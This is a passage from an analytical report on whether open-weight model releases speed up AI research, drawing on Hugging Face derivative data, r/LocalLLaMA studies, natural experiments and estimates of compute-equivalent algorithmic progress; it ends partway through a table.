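### An index of which models redirect later work

A large tree shows that a model was popular, but not whether its descendants gave later developers a new starting point. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* by adapting an index from the study of scientific citations. They downloaded 2,556,240 records from Hugging Face in February 2026 and identified each model's parent from its labels where possible, and otherwise from its configuration or model card. The resulting network included about 685,000 models, or 27%, and its largest connected group contained 44% of these.

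For a model with a recorded parent, the index looks at the models that people release in the next 90 days and sorts them into three groups:

- *X* is the number that build on the model but not on its parent.
- *Y* is the number that build on both, for example by merging them.
- *Z* is the number that build on the parent but not on the model.

The index is

(*X* − *Z*) / (*X* + *Y* + *Z*)

with a tiny constant added below the line to avoid dividing by zero. It is 1 if all later work moves to the new model and −1 if all of it stays with the parent. In the example that Wei and colleagues give, three later models build on the new one alone, one on both and two on the parent alone. The index is (3 − 2)/(3 + 1 + 2) = 1/6, or 0.167, a slight shift towards the new model.

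Wei and colleagues could calculate the index for the 29,286 models that had a parent and at least one descendant. The mean was −0.53, and the largest cluster was near −1, so most models extended a line in which developers kept using the parent. Scores tended to rise with the number of direct derivatives, but the trend line crossed zero only at about 149 derivatives. Larger models scored slightly higher, with a median of −0.80 above 10 billion parameters and −0.96 below 1 billion.

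These models make up only about 5% of the models with a recorded parent, and nobody had built on the other 95%.

The index compares each model with its parent, so the low mean does not imply that most derivatives were unimportant. Suppose a new version of Qwen2.5-7B gets 20 derivatives in 90 days, more than almost any other fine-tune, while Qwen2.5-7B gets 500. The new version's index is (20 − 500)/520 = −0.92. A model also scores exactly −1 if nobody builds on it in the first 90 days but somebody builds on its parent. Slow adoption does not seem to explain the overall pattern, since extending the period to 180 days pushed more scores towards −1.

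Two other features of the index limit its value for studying algorithmic progress. Original base models have no parents and so get no score, which leaves out releases such as LLaMA and Mistral 7B that had the best chance of redirecting other people's work. The index also tracks weights rather than methods. A model made by applying Zephyr's published recipe to Mistral 7B counts as a descendant of Mistral, so Zephyr's score falls when others use its method. The results of Wei and colleagues are therefore good evidence that developers concentrate on a few base models, but weak evidence about where new ideas come from.

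### Downloads and derivatives in 2026

Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网, but few are widely used. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report, states that 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads and that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

Downloads are a poor guide to research. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters accounted for 83% of all downloads, and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, which they suggest is used for content moderation. Lifetime totals also favor older models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that no model released in 2026 had reached the top 25 by August.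 It also reports that coding agents had become a direct source of traffic, so a download doesn't necessarily mean that a researcher is experimenting with the model.

Counts of derivatives come closer to measuring what people build. The analyst firm Constellation Research quotes the summer report as saying that Qwen had 151,448 derivatives, 2.6 times Meta's total, and Google had 82,506. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, and by the end of November there were more than 170,000. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's own count was already above 300,000 in August. Alibaba may include models on other websites, such as ModelScope, which many Chinese developers use.

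An undated table from Hugging Face breaks down an earlier count by type. Black Forest Labs, in the third row, makes image generators.

| Original developer | All derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tuned models | Quantised copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 |
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 37,779 | 812 | 211 |
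| Meta (excluding its Facebook account) | 38,818 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 |

Adapters make up 70% of Qwen's derivatives. Without them, Qwen's lead over Google in derivatives shrinks from 80% to about 12%, and Google's models have more fine-tuned versions than Alibaba's. LoRA and QLoRA reduced the computing resources needed to make adapters, so part of the growth in derivatives results from earlier progress in fine-tuning. That growth does not necessarily mean that people are discovering new methods at the same rate.

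A derivative may involve no discovery. A quantised copy usually applies an existing program to an existing model, and an adapter may be a beginner's exercise. If the QLoRA team had uploaded every model it trained for its paper, the count of derivatives would have risen by more than 1,000, while SuperHOT, kaiokendev's adapter with position interpolation, would have added one. Lambert and Brand reduce some of this noise by following only about 1,500 main models and combining downloads and derivatives with data on performance and commercial use. Their figures are therefore a better measure of adoption, but they don't measure invention.

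### What people on r/LocalLLaMA do with open models

Researchers have to read what people write about altering models to learn why they do it and how they use the results. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, the Reddit forum where bloc97 posted NTK-aware scaling, in *Open AI in the Wild*. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 and used a program to group the posts into 56 topics. They then selected heavily discussed posts from the 23 most relevant topics for close reading. The paper gives the number of selected posts as 134 in one place and 124 in another.

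Most of the reasons members gave for using open models had little to do with research. They wanted to keep private data on their own computers, and they complained that companies changed closed models without warning and broke their work. One member had processed 8 billion tokens at home for $20 in electricity and estimated that the cheapest online service would have charged $400. Others wanted models without content filters, for horror stories or erotic role-play. Low running costs did encourage people to experiment, because a failed attempt on their own machine cost almost nothing.

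Members also improved one another's work, often after someone posted something useful but unfinished. The creator of WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tuned model with a new training method, could not afford to train larger versions. Other members donated computing time, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared quantised copies. When someone tested how much quality a model lost at different levels of quantisation, others added their own results. Members worked on context windows in much the same way in mid-2023.

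Much of what members built was software that worked with many models. They supported a common file format, GGUF, after repeated changes to older formats had broken their programs. One member made a more stable version of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Another built AutoRAG, a toolkit for testing systems that look up documents before answering, in response to a discussion about such testing. Family trees on Hugging Face leave out this work because it produces no new model. Such code is usually on GitHub, which had more than 5 million AI-related projects by late 2025, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

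Lee and colleagues relate these habits to the findings of *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which studied the download history of 851,000 models. It describes a layer of "developer intermediaries" who make other people's models more efficient or adapt them for artistic purposes. Similarly, people on r/LocalLLaMA mostly made existing methods easier to use, test and combine. This can speed up other people's research, but it is not itself algorithmic progress.

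The forum study is better evidence of how members cooperate than of how often they succeed. Posts with many comments are more likely to be about projects that attracted help, and most unfinished projects may have stayed unfinished. A single researcher also sorted all the passages by theme.

Many members cared more about weights than about training code or data. One called the source material for language models "economically useless", since hardly anyone could afford to retrain one. That view is reasonable for people who fine-tune and run models, but it would not suit contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, who train models from scratch.

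One forum member credited Meta with more than half of the interesting projects built up to then. Neither the forum nor Hugging Face's records can show whether that is true. Earlier research cited by Lee and colleagues found that users switch quickly when a better model appears, so without LLaMA some would have used another model, while others might have done nothing. To estimate how many would have done each, researchers need a comparison group that the release did not affect, which natural experiments try to provide.

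## Natural experiments on releases

Nobody can observe how research would have gone in 2023 without LLaMA. For problems like this, economists look for a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for some people but not for others, and compare the two groups. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring leading laboratories to publish small versions of their models, calls LLaMA's release a natural experiment but has no comparison group. Its evidence includes about 15,800 citations of the LLaMA paper and more than 7.7 million downloads of the most popular variant.

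### Comparing two changes

The usual method is difference-in-differences. In this invented example, two groups of programmers make the following average numbers of code changes per week before and after a company releases a language model.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model researchers | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Web developers | 8 | 10 | +2 |

The web developers had no use for the model, so their increase must have another cause, such as the end of the holidays. Subtracting the developers' increase from the researchers' leaves an estimated effect of 4 changes per week. This method does not require the two groups to start at the same level.

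They do have to be on parallel trends, meaning that without the release the researchers' activity would also have risen by 2. Nobody can observe whether this is true. If the field was booming and the researchers would have made 5 more changes anyway, the release added only 1. Economists therefore look at the weeks before the release. If the gap between the groups was already widening, it would probably have kept widening without the release.

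The estimate also depends on whether the two groups are assumed to change by the same amount or by the same percentage. The web developers' figure rose by 25%. If the researchers' figure would also have risen by 25% without the release, it would have reached 12.5, and the estimated effect would be 3.5 instead of 4.

### GitHub activity after LLaMA

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) applied this method to the release of LLaMA. The treated group was about 6,400 people who had contributed to the published code of language-model papers, excluding Meta's employees. The control group was about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects outside AI, such as the web framework Django and the game engine Godot. Habibi followed both groups for 21 weeks and counted their GitHub contributions, which include code changes, reviews, bug reports and proposals. The outcome was each person's weekly total relative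 to their own average before the release.

| Comparison | Estimated increase (%) |
|---|---|
| All researchers | 120 |
| All researchers, allowing each group its own straight-line trend | 134 |
| All researchers, with the control group reweighted to match their earlier trend | 111 |
| Academics | 135 |
| Researchers in industry | 89 |
| All researchers, using only days before GPT-4's release | 34 |
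| The same days, allowing straight-line trends | 62 |

Habibi summarises the results as an increase of 40–140%. This is an average of percentages, which people who had contributed little before can dominate, so total activity may have risen by much less. If one person goes from 1 contribution a week to 3 and another goes from 50 to 52, the average increase is 102%, while the total rises by only 8%. Using plain counts, Habibi estimated 0.78 extra contributions per person per week. Another regression on the counts gave 1.133, which appears to be a ratio and would mean that total activity rose by about 13%.

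The researchers' activity was already rising faster than the control group's before the release. Habibi calls this earlier trend moderate, and allowing for a straight-line trend did not reduce the estimate. But interest in language models may have been accelerating after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, which a straight line cannot capture. Habibi's window extends at least twelve weeks past LLaMA's release, which leaves at most eight weeks before it, so the study has no baseline from before ChatGPT's release.

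The way Habibi chose researchers may have added to the problem. Habibi identified them from papers that appeared between 2019 and January 2024, apparently including papers from after LLaMA's release. Someone who took up language models in the spring of 2023 and published that autumn would then count as treated, but would probably have been writing more code that spring even without LLaMA.

GPT-4 came out on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA. To rule out GPT-4 as the cause of the increase, Habibi repeated the analysis with daily data ending on 13 March. The increase was smaller but still statistically significant, and the daily figures show no jump after GPT-4. This check is useful, but it uses only about ten days of data from after LLaMA's release, because Habibi left out the first week. It also cannot rule out an effect from the ChatGPT API, which OpenAI opened to programmers on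 1 March.

The leak makes the timing harder to interpret. It came about a week after Meta's announcement, and the estimates omit that week, which was nearly all of the time when people could get LLaMA only from Meta. The estimates therefore combine the effects of approved and leaked copies. The researchers' activity fell sharply during the omitted week, and Habibi suggests that they were exploring the new model, though few of them could have had Meta's approval yet.

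Habibi also counted code changes in public projects only, which are closer to shared research. These changes rose clearly among academics. The estimated increase in industry was about two thirds as large but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence that the two groups responded differently, because the gap between the estimates could be due to chance.

Habibi's study is good evidence that language-model researchers became more active in the spring of 2023, but much weaker evidence that LLaMA was the reason. Habibi had no data on who used LLaMA and acknowledges that this, together with the surge of research at the time, makes causal claims difficult. The stated aim was to show that a release can stimulate research, not to measure by how much. The study also does not measure whether anyone found better methods, and, as with counts of derivative models, more activity on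 GitHub does not necessarily mean more discoveries.

*Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025), which summarises a Linux Foundation report that Meta commissioned, also lists the link between openness and invention among the subjects that still need research.

### Developers who changed direction after Llama 2

Habibi distinguishes two ways a release could help. If researchers only replace a worse open model with a better one, the technology improves once. If the release also leads them to do more research, the technology may keep improving faster. A third possibility is that people do the same amount of work on something else.

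*Foundation Models and AI Innovation* (Wu, Lin and Li, 2025) compares developers of text-generation models on Hugging Face with developers of other kinds of model. After Meta released Llama 2, the text-generation developers moved some of their effort into other areas. Experienced developers narrowed their focus, which the paper interprets as an attempt to stay distinctive now that anyone could download a good text model. Less experienced developers tried a wider range of applications.

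When a release leads developers to stop training their own models, progress could speed up or slow down. A developer who stops training a mediocre text model because Llama 2 is better avoids duplicating work. But if an experienced developer gives up on a promising alternative, the field loses an experiment. Both cases lower the number of new models, so that number can't be used to tell them apart.

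The shift also complicates the comparison because text developers who move into images or speech may affect the people already working there, who are the control group. Other events could also have drawn text developers to these fields. For example, Stability AI released the weights of its image generator SDXL eight days after Llama 2's release.

### Genes, mice and cell collections

Economists have better evidence from biology, where companies restricted access to some research materials and not to others. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) studied the race to sequence the human genome between a public project and the company Celera. The public project put each gene's sequence online within a day. Celera published a draft genome in 2001 and let academics use it free for non-commercial research but not redistribute it. Companies had to pay for access and negotiate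 a licence for any commercial product. By one account, drug companies paid $5–15 million a year. Celera's restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene, and the project had sequenced all of them by 2003.

Of 27,882 genes, 1,682 spent some time under Celera's restrictions. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Companies and laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. These gaps exaggerate the effect, because the public project had deliberately started with some genes of known medical importance. Williams dealt with this in three ways:

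- **Accounting for earlier interest.** After allowing for how many papers scientists had published on each gene before 2001, Williams still found 20–30% less later research and product development on Celera's genes.
- **Following each gene over time.** Publications on a gene rose in the first year after the restrictions ended and stayed higher. This comparison removes any lasting difference between genes.
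- **Comparing release dates.** The restrictions ended in 2002 for 1,047 genes and in 2003 for 635. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene was in, so the timing was close to random.

In the last comparison, the two groups of genes soon had similar numbers of publications per year, but years later the genes released in 2003 were still less likely to have a known link to a human trait. This is consistent with scientists losing a year of research during the extra year of restriction and never making it up.

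Restrictions on laboratory mice had a similar effect. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied agreements signed by the US National Institutes of Health in the late 1990s that relaxed the conditions the chemical company DuPont had placed on academics who used certain genetically engineered mice. The study linked each type of mouse to the paper that described it and compared later work on mice covered by the agreements with later work on mice that were not. According to Williams, an earlier version of the study found that citations to the affected papers rose by 20–40% relative to the others.

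Murray and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to more varied research. Easier access brought in new researchers and new lines of inquiry, and scientists did not create fewer new mice. Something similar happened in the spring and summer of 2023, when outsiders such as bloc97 worked on problems that companies were also studying.

To use a material, researchers need a reliable sample as well as permission. In *A Penny for your Quotes?* (2007), Furman and Stern examined biological resource centres, public collections that store cells and microbes, check their identity and send them to other laboratories. Using citations as a measure, they found that scientists built more on a discovery once its materials were in such a collection. A fixed, downloadable copy of a model similarly lets others check a result.

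These studies are more convincing than the ones on LLaMA because they compare many restricted and unrestricted materials, and because access changed for reasons largely unrelated to how promising each material was. Williams compared 1,682 genes with thousands of others, while the LLaMA studies have only one release to examine, and Meta chose its timing.

Some of the findings probably apply to models. Celera's terms resembled LLaMA's first licence, which allowed research but not commercial use, and follow-on work still suffered. A restrictive licence can therefore slow research even when academics have free access. The finding about entry also seems likely to apply, since newcomers have the least money to pay for access or to train a substitute.

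The effect sizes in the biological studies are less likely to carry over to language models. Restricting one model may do less damage than restricting one gene, because someone who could not get LLaMA could use OPT, while a scientist who studies Huntington's disease needs one particular gene. Models also go out of date within a year or two, which limits how long any loss can last. Both the biological studies and the research on models are limited because they count papers, citations and products rather than improvements in method.

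Williams cautions that, for policy purposes, the estimate takes Celera's work as given. Competition from Celera may have made the public project finish sooner, and Celera might not have begun sequencing the genome without the prospect of selling its data. Similarly, a rule that forced developers to release weights could increase research on existing models but give companies less reason to train new ones.

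### Who contributes when a company gives up control

A company can publish its work and still control how it develops, as Meta did for years with the open-source software library PyTorch. In September 2022, Meta transferred PyTorch to a new foundation under the non-profit Linux Foundation, where a board of several companies would decide the project's direction. Anyone could use the code both before and after the transfer.

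*Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. The share of contributors from outside companies who were active in an average month rose from 11.2% before the transfer to 15.0% after it. Among contributors with no known company, the share rose from 3.6% to 4.4%. The first increase is 3.1 percentage points larger than the second, which puts the share of active contributors from outside companies about a quarter above what it would otherwise have been.

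That estimate is uncertain. It was statistically significant for the six months before the announcement, when Meta had told a few companies about the plan, but not for the year after it. It is also smaller if the groups are compared by percentage growth. Activity among people with no known company rose by 22%, and if activity among the outside companies' contributors would have risen by the same percentage without the transfer, the transfer added only about 10%. But the transfer may have encouraged people with no known company too, in which case the estimate is too low.

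Yue and Nagle found that the increase came from chip manufacturers. Firms that used PyTorch in their own products or rented out computers did not contribute more. A chipmaker has to write a lot of code to make PyTorch run on its chips, and Meta could once have made that code useless by dropping support for the chips. A shared board reduced this risk. Yue and Nagle found the same pattern when they added TensorFlow, Google's rival library, as a comparison.

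Meta's participation fell after the transfer, so the total number of active contributors rose only slightly. Meta had written more than 70% of the code changes, so even a modest cut could offset a large percentage increase from other contributors. The study concerns software, and making PyTorch work on more chips is different from finding a better training method. But it suggests that some companies hold back from improving a shared project when another company can change the terms later. A developer that tightens its licence from one model to the next, as Moonshot did between Kimi K2 and K3, could create the same worry.

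### Bans and export controls

Developers often time model releases in response to the same boom that drives research, which makes the effect of a release hard to isolate. Governments sometimes change access for unrelated reasons, which reduces this problem. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to study programmers. It argues that a sudden loss of access is easier to interpret than adoption, because people who choose to adopt a tool may already be more skilled or motivated.

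In a similar event, a US export-control directive cut off all customers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a leading closed model, for 19 days from 12 June 2026. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout. Most of the Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on a programming benchmark.

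The outcome was the share of proposed code changes that a project accepted within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised it by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3, so the true effect could be zero. The programmers did not propose fewer changes during the suspension, averaging 4.8 a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it.

The measure had little room to change, however. Projects had accepted 92.7% of these programmers' changes before Fable 5 existed, and in a sample of 2,019 changes, authors had approved 95% of the accepted ones themselves. Hua's result still illustrates how much a model's effect depends on its substitutes. If people can switch within a day to a model that is nearly as good, losing the best one may hardly affect ordinary work. Similarly, a release that is only slightly better than existing models may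 add little.

American export controls on chips can be used to test why people turn to open models. *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the controls, Chinese developers increased their engagement with open language-model projects substantially more than American developers did. Another version of the paper, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), describes the measure as a weekly count of how often people copied projects on GitHub to work on them, taken around four policy changes between August 2022 and December 2024.

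Scarce chips could well make shared weights more valuable. But the last of the four export-rule changes came on 2 December 2024, only weeks before DeepSeek released V3 and R1, and those models would have attracted Chinese developers whatever the rules were.

The effect of a developer ceasing to release weights would be harder to measure than the effect of a government cutting off a closed model overnight, because people keep the weights they have already downloaded. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed in 2026, Llama's users could keep their old models or move to Qwen. Any loss to research would have built up gradually as the old weights fell behind, leaving no clear date for a before-and-after comparison.

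## How much algorithmic progress needs large-scale compute

Some researchers measure algorithmic progress by estimating how much less compute a model needs each year to reach the same level of performance, rather than by counting papers, code changes or products. Their results help show what people with shared models and a few chips can contribute. If the methods that matter come only from experiments on thousands of chips, open release can spread progress but do little to create it.

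### The estimate of a halving every eight months

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, published the estimate that much later work starts from. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores for predicting standard texts. They then fitted an equation in which the error falls as a model gets more parameters *N* and more training tokens *D*, and in which both count for more every year:

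error = *A* / (*N* · e^(*at*))^α + *B* / (*D* · e^(*bt*))^β

Here *t* is time in years, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which researchers learn to get more out of each parameter and each token. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so better methods multiply effective compute by e^(*a*+*b*) each year.

In the best fit, it took 8.4 months for the compute needed for a given score to fall by half, which is a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval for this halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Combining the ten best equations gave a slightly faster rate and an estimated total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The compute developers used grew about a million-fold over the same years, so this growth contributed more than the improvement in methods did.

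The group had doubts about the total. No two models in their data differed in efficiency by a factor close to 22,000, and the equation assumes that a new method helps small models as much as large ones. The equation also cannot distinguish gains from better training text from gains from better use of the same text.

The benefit of extra data also has to be estimated from models whose methods differed. If developers with weaker methods tended to compensate with more data, extra data would look less useful than it is, and some of its benefit would be counted as yearly progress. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) compares the fitted benefit of data with the benefit in experiments that hold the method fixed. As a first approximation, the comparison implies that the 2024 estimate overstates the yearly rate about ninefold, which would turn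 a halving time of eight months into about six years. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Other approaches give faster rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that matched older ones with less compute and finds yearly gains of 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. A model that reaches a level others have already reached may have learned from their output, so the 60× figure is a better measure of how fast models catch up than of how fast the frontier advances. Ho guesses that the rate for all training, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that it is between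 2× and 50×.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a low estimate of 3.2× per year, which was derived from the falling prices of open-weight models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The estimates vary too widely to support a precise figure, and they don't show which methods produced the gains.

### Rebuilding the total from separate methods

In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to estimate how much each method contributed to the 22,000. They began with ablations on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, using a model with only 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one modern component at a time for an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

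| Modern component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer | Normalising after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Fixed wave patterns for positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

The combined gain was smaller than the separate gains suggest. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a modern Transformer 21.7 times the efficiency of an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9 times. Removing one part from a system designed around it probably does extra damage, so tests that remove a single part exaggerate what that part contributes. Even after including generous estimates from other papers for better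 data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs, the total efficiency gain for small models was about 76-fold.

The MIT group then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gain grew. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of how unpredictable the text is in itself. What remained fell steadily with compute *C*:

LSTM: 39.7 · *C*^(−0.067)

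Transformer: 86.2 · *C*^(−0.093)

The Transformer's error falls faster, so the curves keep moving apart. Setting the two errors equal gives the gain as a function of the LSTM's compute:

*f*(*C*) ∝ *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = *C*^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77.

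The group found one other change whose benefit depends on scale, a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, an OpenAI team led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022, recommending that developers increase both about equally, or about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase in compute. The two rules give similar results on modest compute budgets but very different results on large ones.

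The table shows the gains over an LSTM for a typical 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The gains multiply together, so the last column compares their logarithms.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16 |
| Everything else the group included | 2.6 | 12 |
| Total | 3,360 | 100 |

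Two changes account for 88% of the total gain. With only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law over a decade. By this account, people training small models from scratch have benefited more from improvements in chips than in methods.

### Why the rate depends on the starting point

Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changes only the amount of compute, which grows as fast as it did for leading models. The company's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year because *f*(*C*) rises with *C*, even though the company has invented nothing new. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2, so by that measure the rate of progress is zero. In an equation that models improvement as a function of the date, like the one from 2024, the effect of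 this growth in compute can appear as progress from new methods.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme example to show why this matters for forecasts. Economists usually model capability as *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. If the true formula were min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, better methods would increase capability only until *A* reached *T*. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect unless *T* also grows. Progress would then look steady for years but stall soon after compute stopped growing.

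The figure of 3,360 is much less certain than the general pattern. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the group extrapolated the curve more than 100,000-fold to reach 2023 budgets. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would fall to 485 or rise to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range. However, few people have tuned large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

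The group may also have understated how much depends on scale, because it assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

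Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with training data either. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that better data explained most of the apparent improvement in algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining open training recipes, from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo 2 (2025), with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12.0-fold gain, and switching recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Switching both gave about a 15-fold gain, less than the 44-fold gain expected if the two multiplied.

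Data may matter less in bigger models, because they have room for mediocre text and need a lot of it. The recipes may also have helped mainly by keeping large training runs from failing, which small experiments cannot measure. Still, Patel and Han's result is more favourable to open work than the MIT group's. All the recipes and text collections were public, and a better public dataset helps people who could not have built it themselves.

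### What it cost to find 36 methods

A method that helps mainly at large scale may still take little compute to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimates the total compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The table gives some of the results. The last column shows how long the experiments would take on eight H100 chips at their full rated speed, which real programs do not reach.

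| Method | Year | Operations | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 hours |
| Rotary position embeddings | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 22 hours |
| Chinchilla's rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 152 days |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 226 days |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 557 days |

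About half of the methods took no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine took almost no compute, mostly because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently, which could be shown without training a model. Some of these still need many chips to test. ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among chips, was tested on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

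The hardware result is weaker than it looks, because Barnett could find hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 methods. Of the twelve methods that used more than 10²² operations, ten have no hardware figure.

Small groups also did not find most of these methods, even when they could have afforded the experiments. In Barnett's table, 29 of the 36 methods came from companies and seven from academics. Google's researchers invented the Transformer on one machine with eight chips, which a university could have paid for. Large companies may have had other advantages, such as more researchers working on the problem.

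Barnett's totals leave out several costs:

- failed experiments that never reached a paper
- the earlier research that each method built on
- later tests, often much larger, that showed a method still worked at scale
- methods that closed laboratories kept to themselves

These omissions make discovery seem to need less compute than it does. But researchers with plenty of compute may use more than they need. For example, the list includes Meta's higher base frequency for rotary embeddings, from a September 2023 paper that used 10²² operations. About three months earlier, bloc97 had posted a similar change, NTK-aware scaling, after testing it on LLaMA without any training.

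Discovering new methods is also becoming more expensive. Among methods that needed a measurable amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the median new method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

These figures matter for proposals to limit dangerous AI by capping training compute. A cap becomes less effective as methods improve, because developers can do more without exceeding it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that caps would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett concludes that even strict caps would not dramatically slow the discovery of new methods, and that export controls on chips would not dramatically slow it in rival countries.

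Gundlach and colleagues' results make caps on the size of training runs look more useful. If the benefit of most methods grows with scale, a cap also limits how much those methods can help. Forethought infers that a firm cap would leave less need to restrict research. It also argues that suppressing new methods would be hard if training runs kept growing, because large experiments make good methods more obvious.

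### Separating compute, shared progress and company technique

Experiments on small models cannot show why one company's finished model beats another's. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and fitted this regression:

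ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures improvement common to all developers, the developer term captures lasting differences between companies, and the remainder covers everything particular to one model. A tenfold increase in compute had an estimated effect of β = 0.79, so an effect of size δ is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). The period effect was 0.69 higher for models from July 2024 onwards than for those from before October 2023, which means the same score took about 7.5 times less compute (10^(0.69/0.79)).

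Models from the months in between already had an effect of 0.70, so the whole shared gain had occurred by June 2024 and the study does not show steady progress. "Shared" means only that developers improved together. They could have learned a method from an open release, hired people who knew it or discovered it independently, and the regression cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Mertens and colleagues used the regression to explain the rise in the top score from 30% with Llama 2 70B to 85% with GPT-4.5. They also used it to explain how the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15% shrank from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The table gives contributions in the units on the left side of the equation.

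| Source | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
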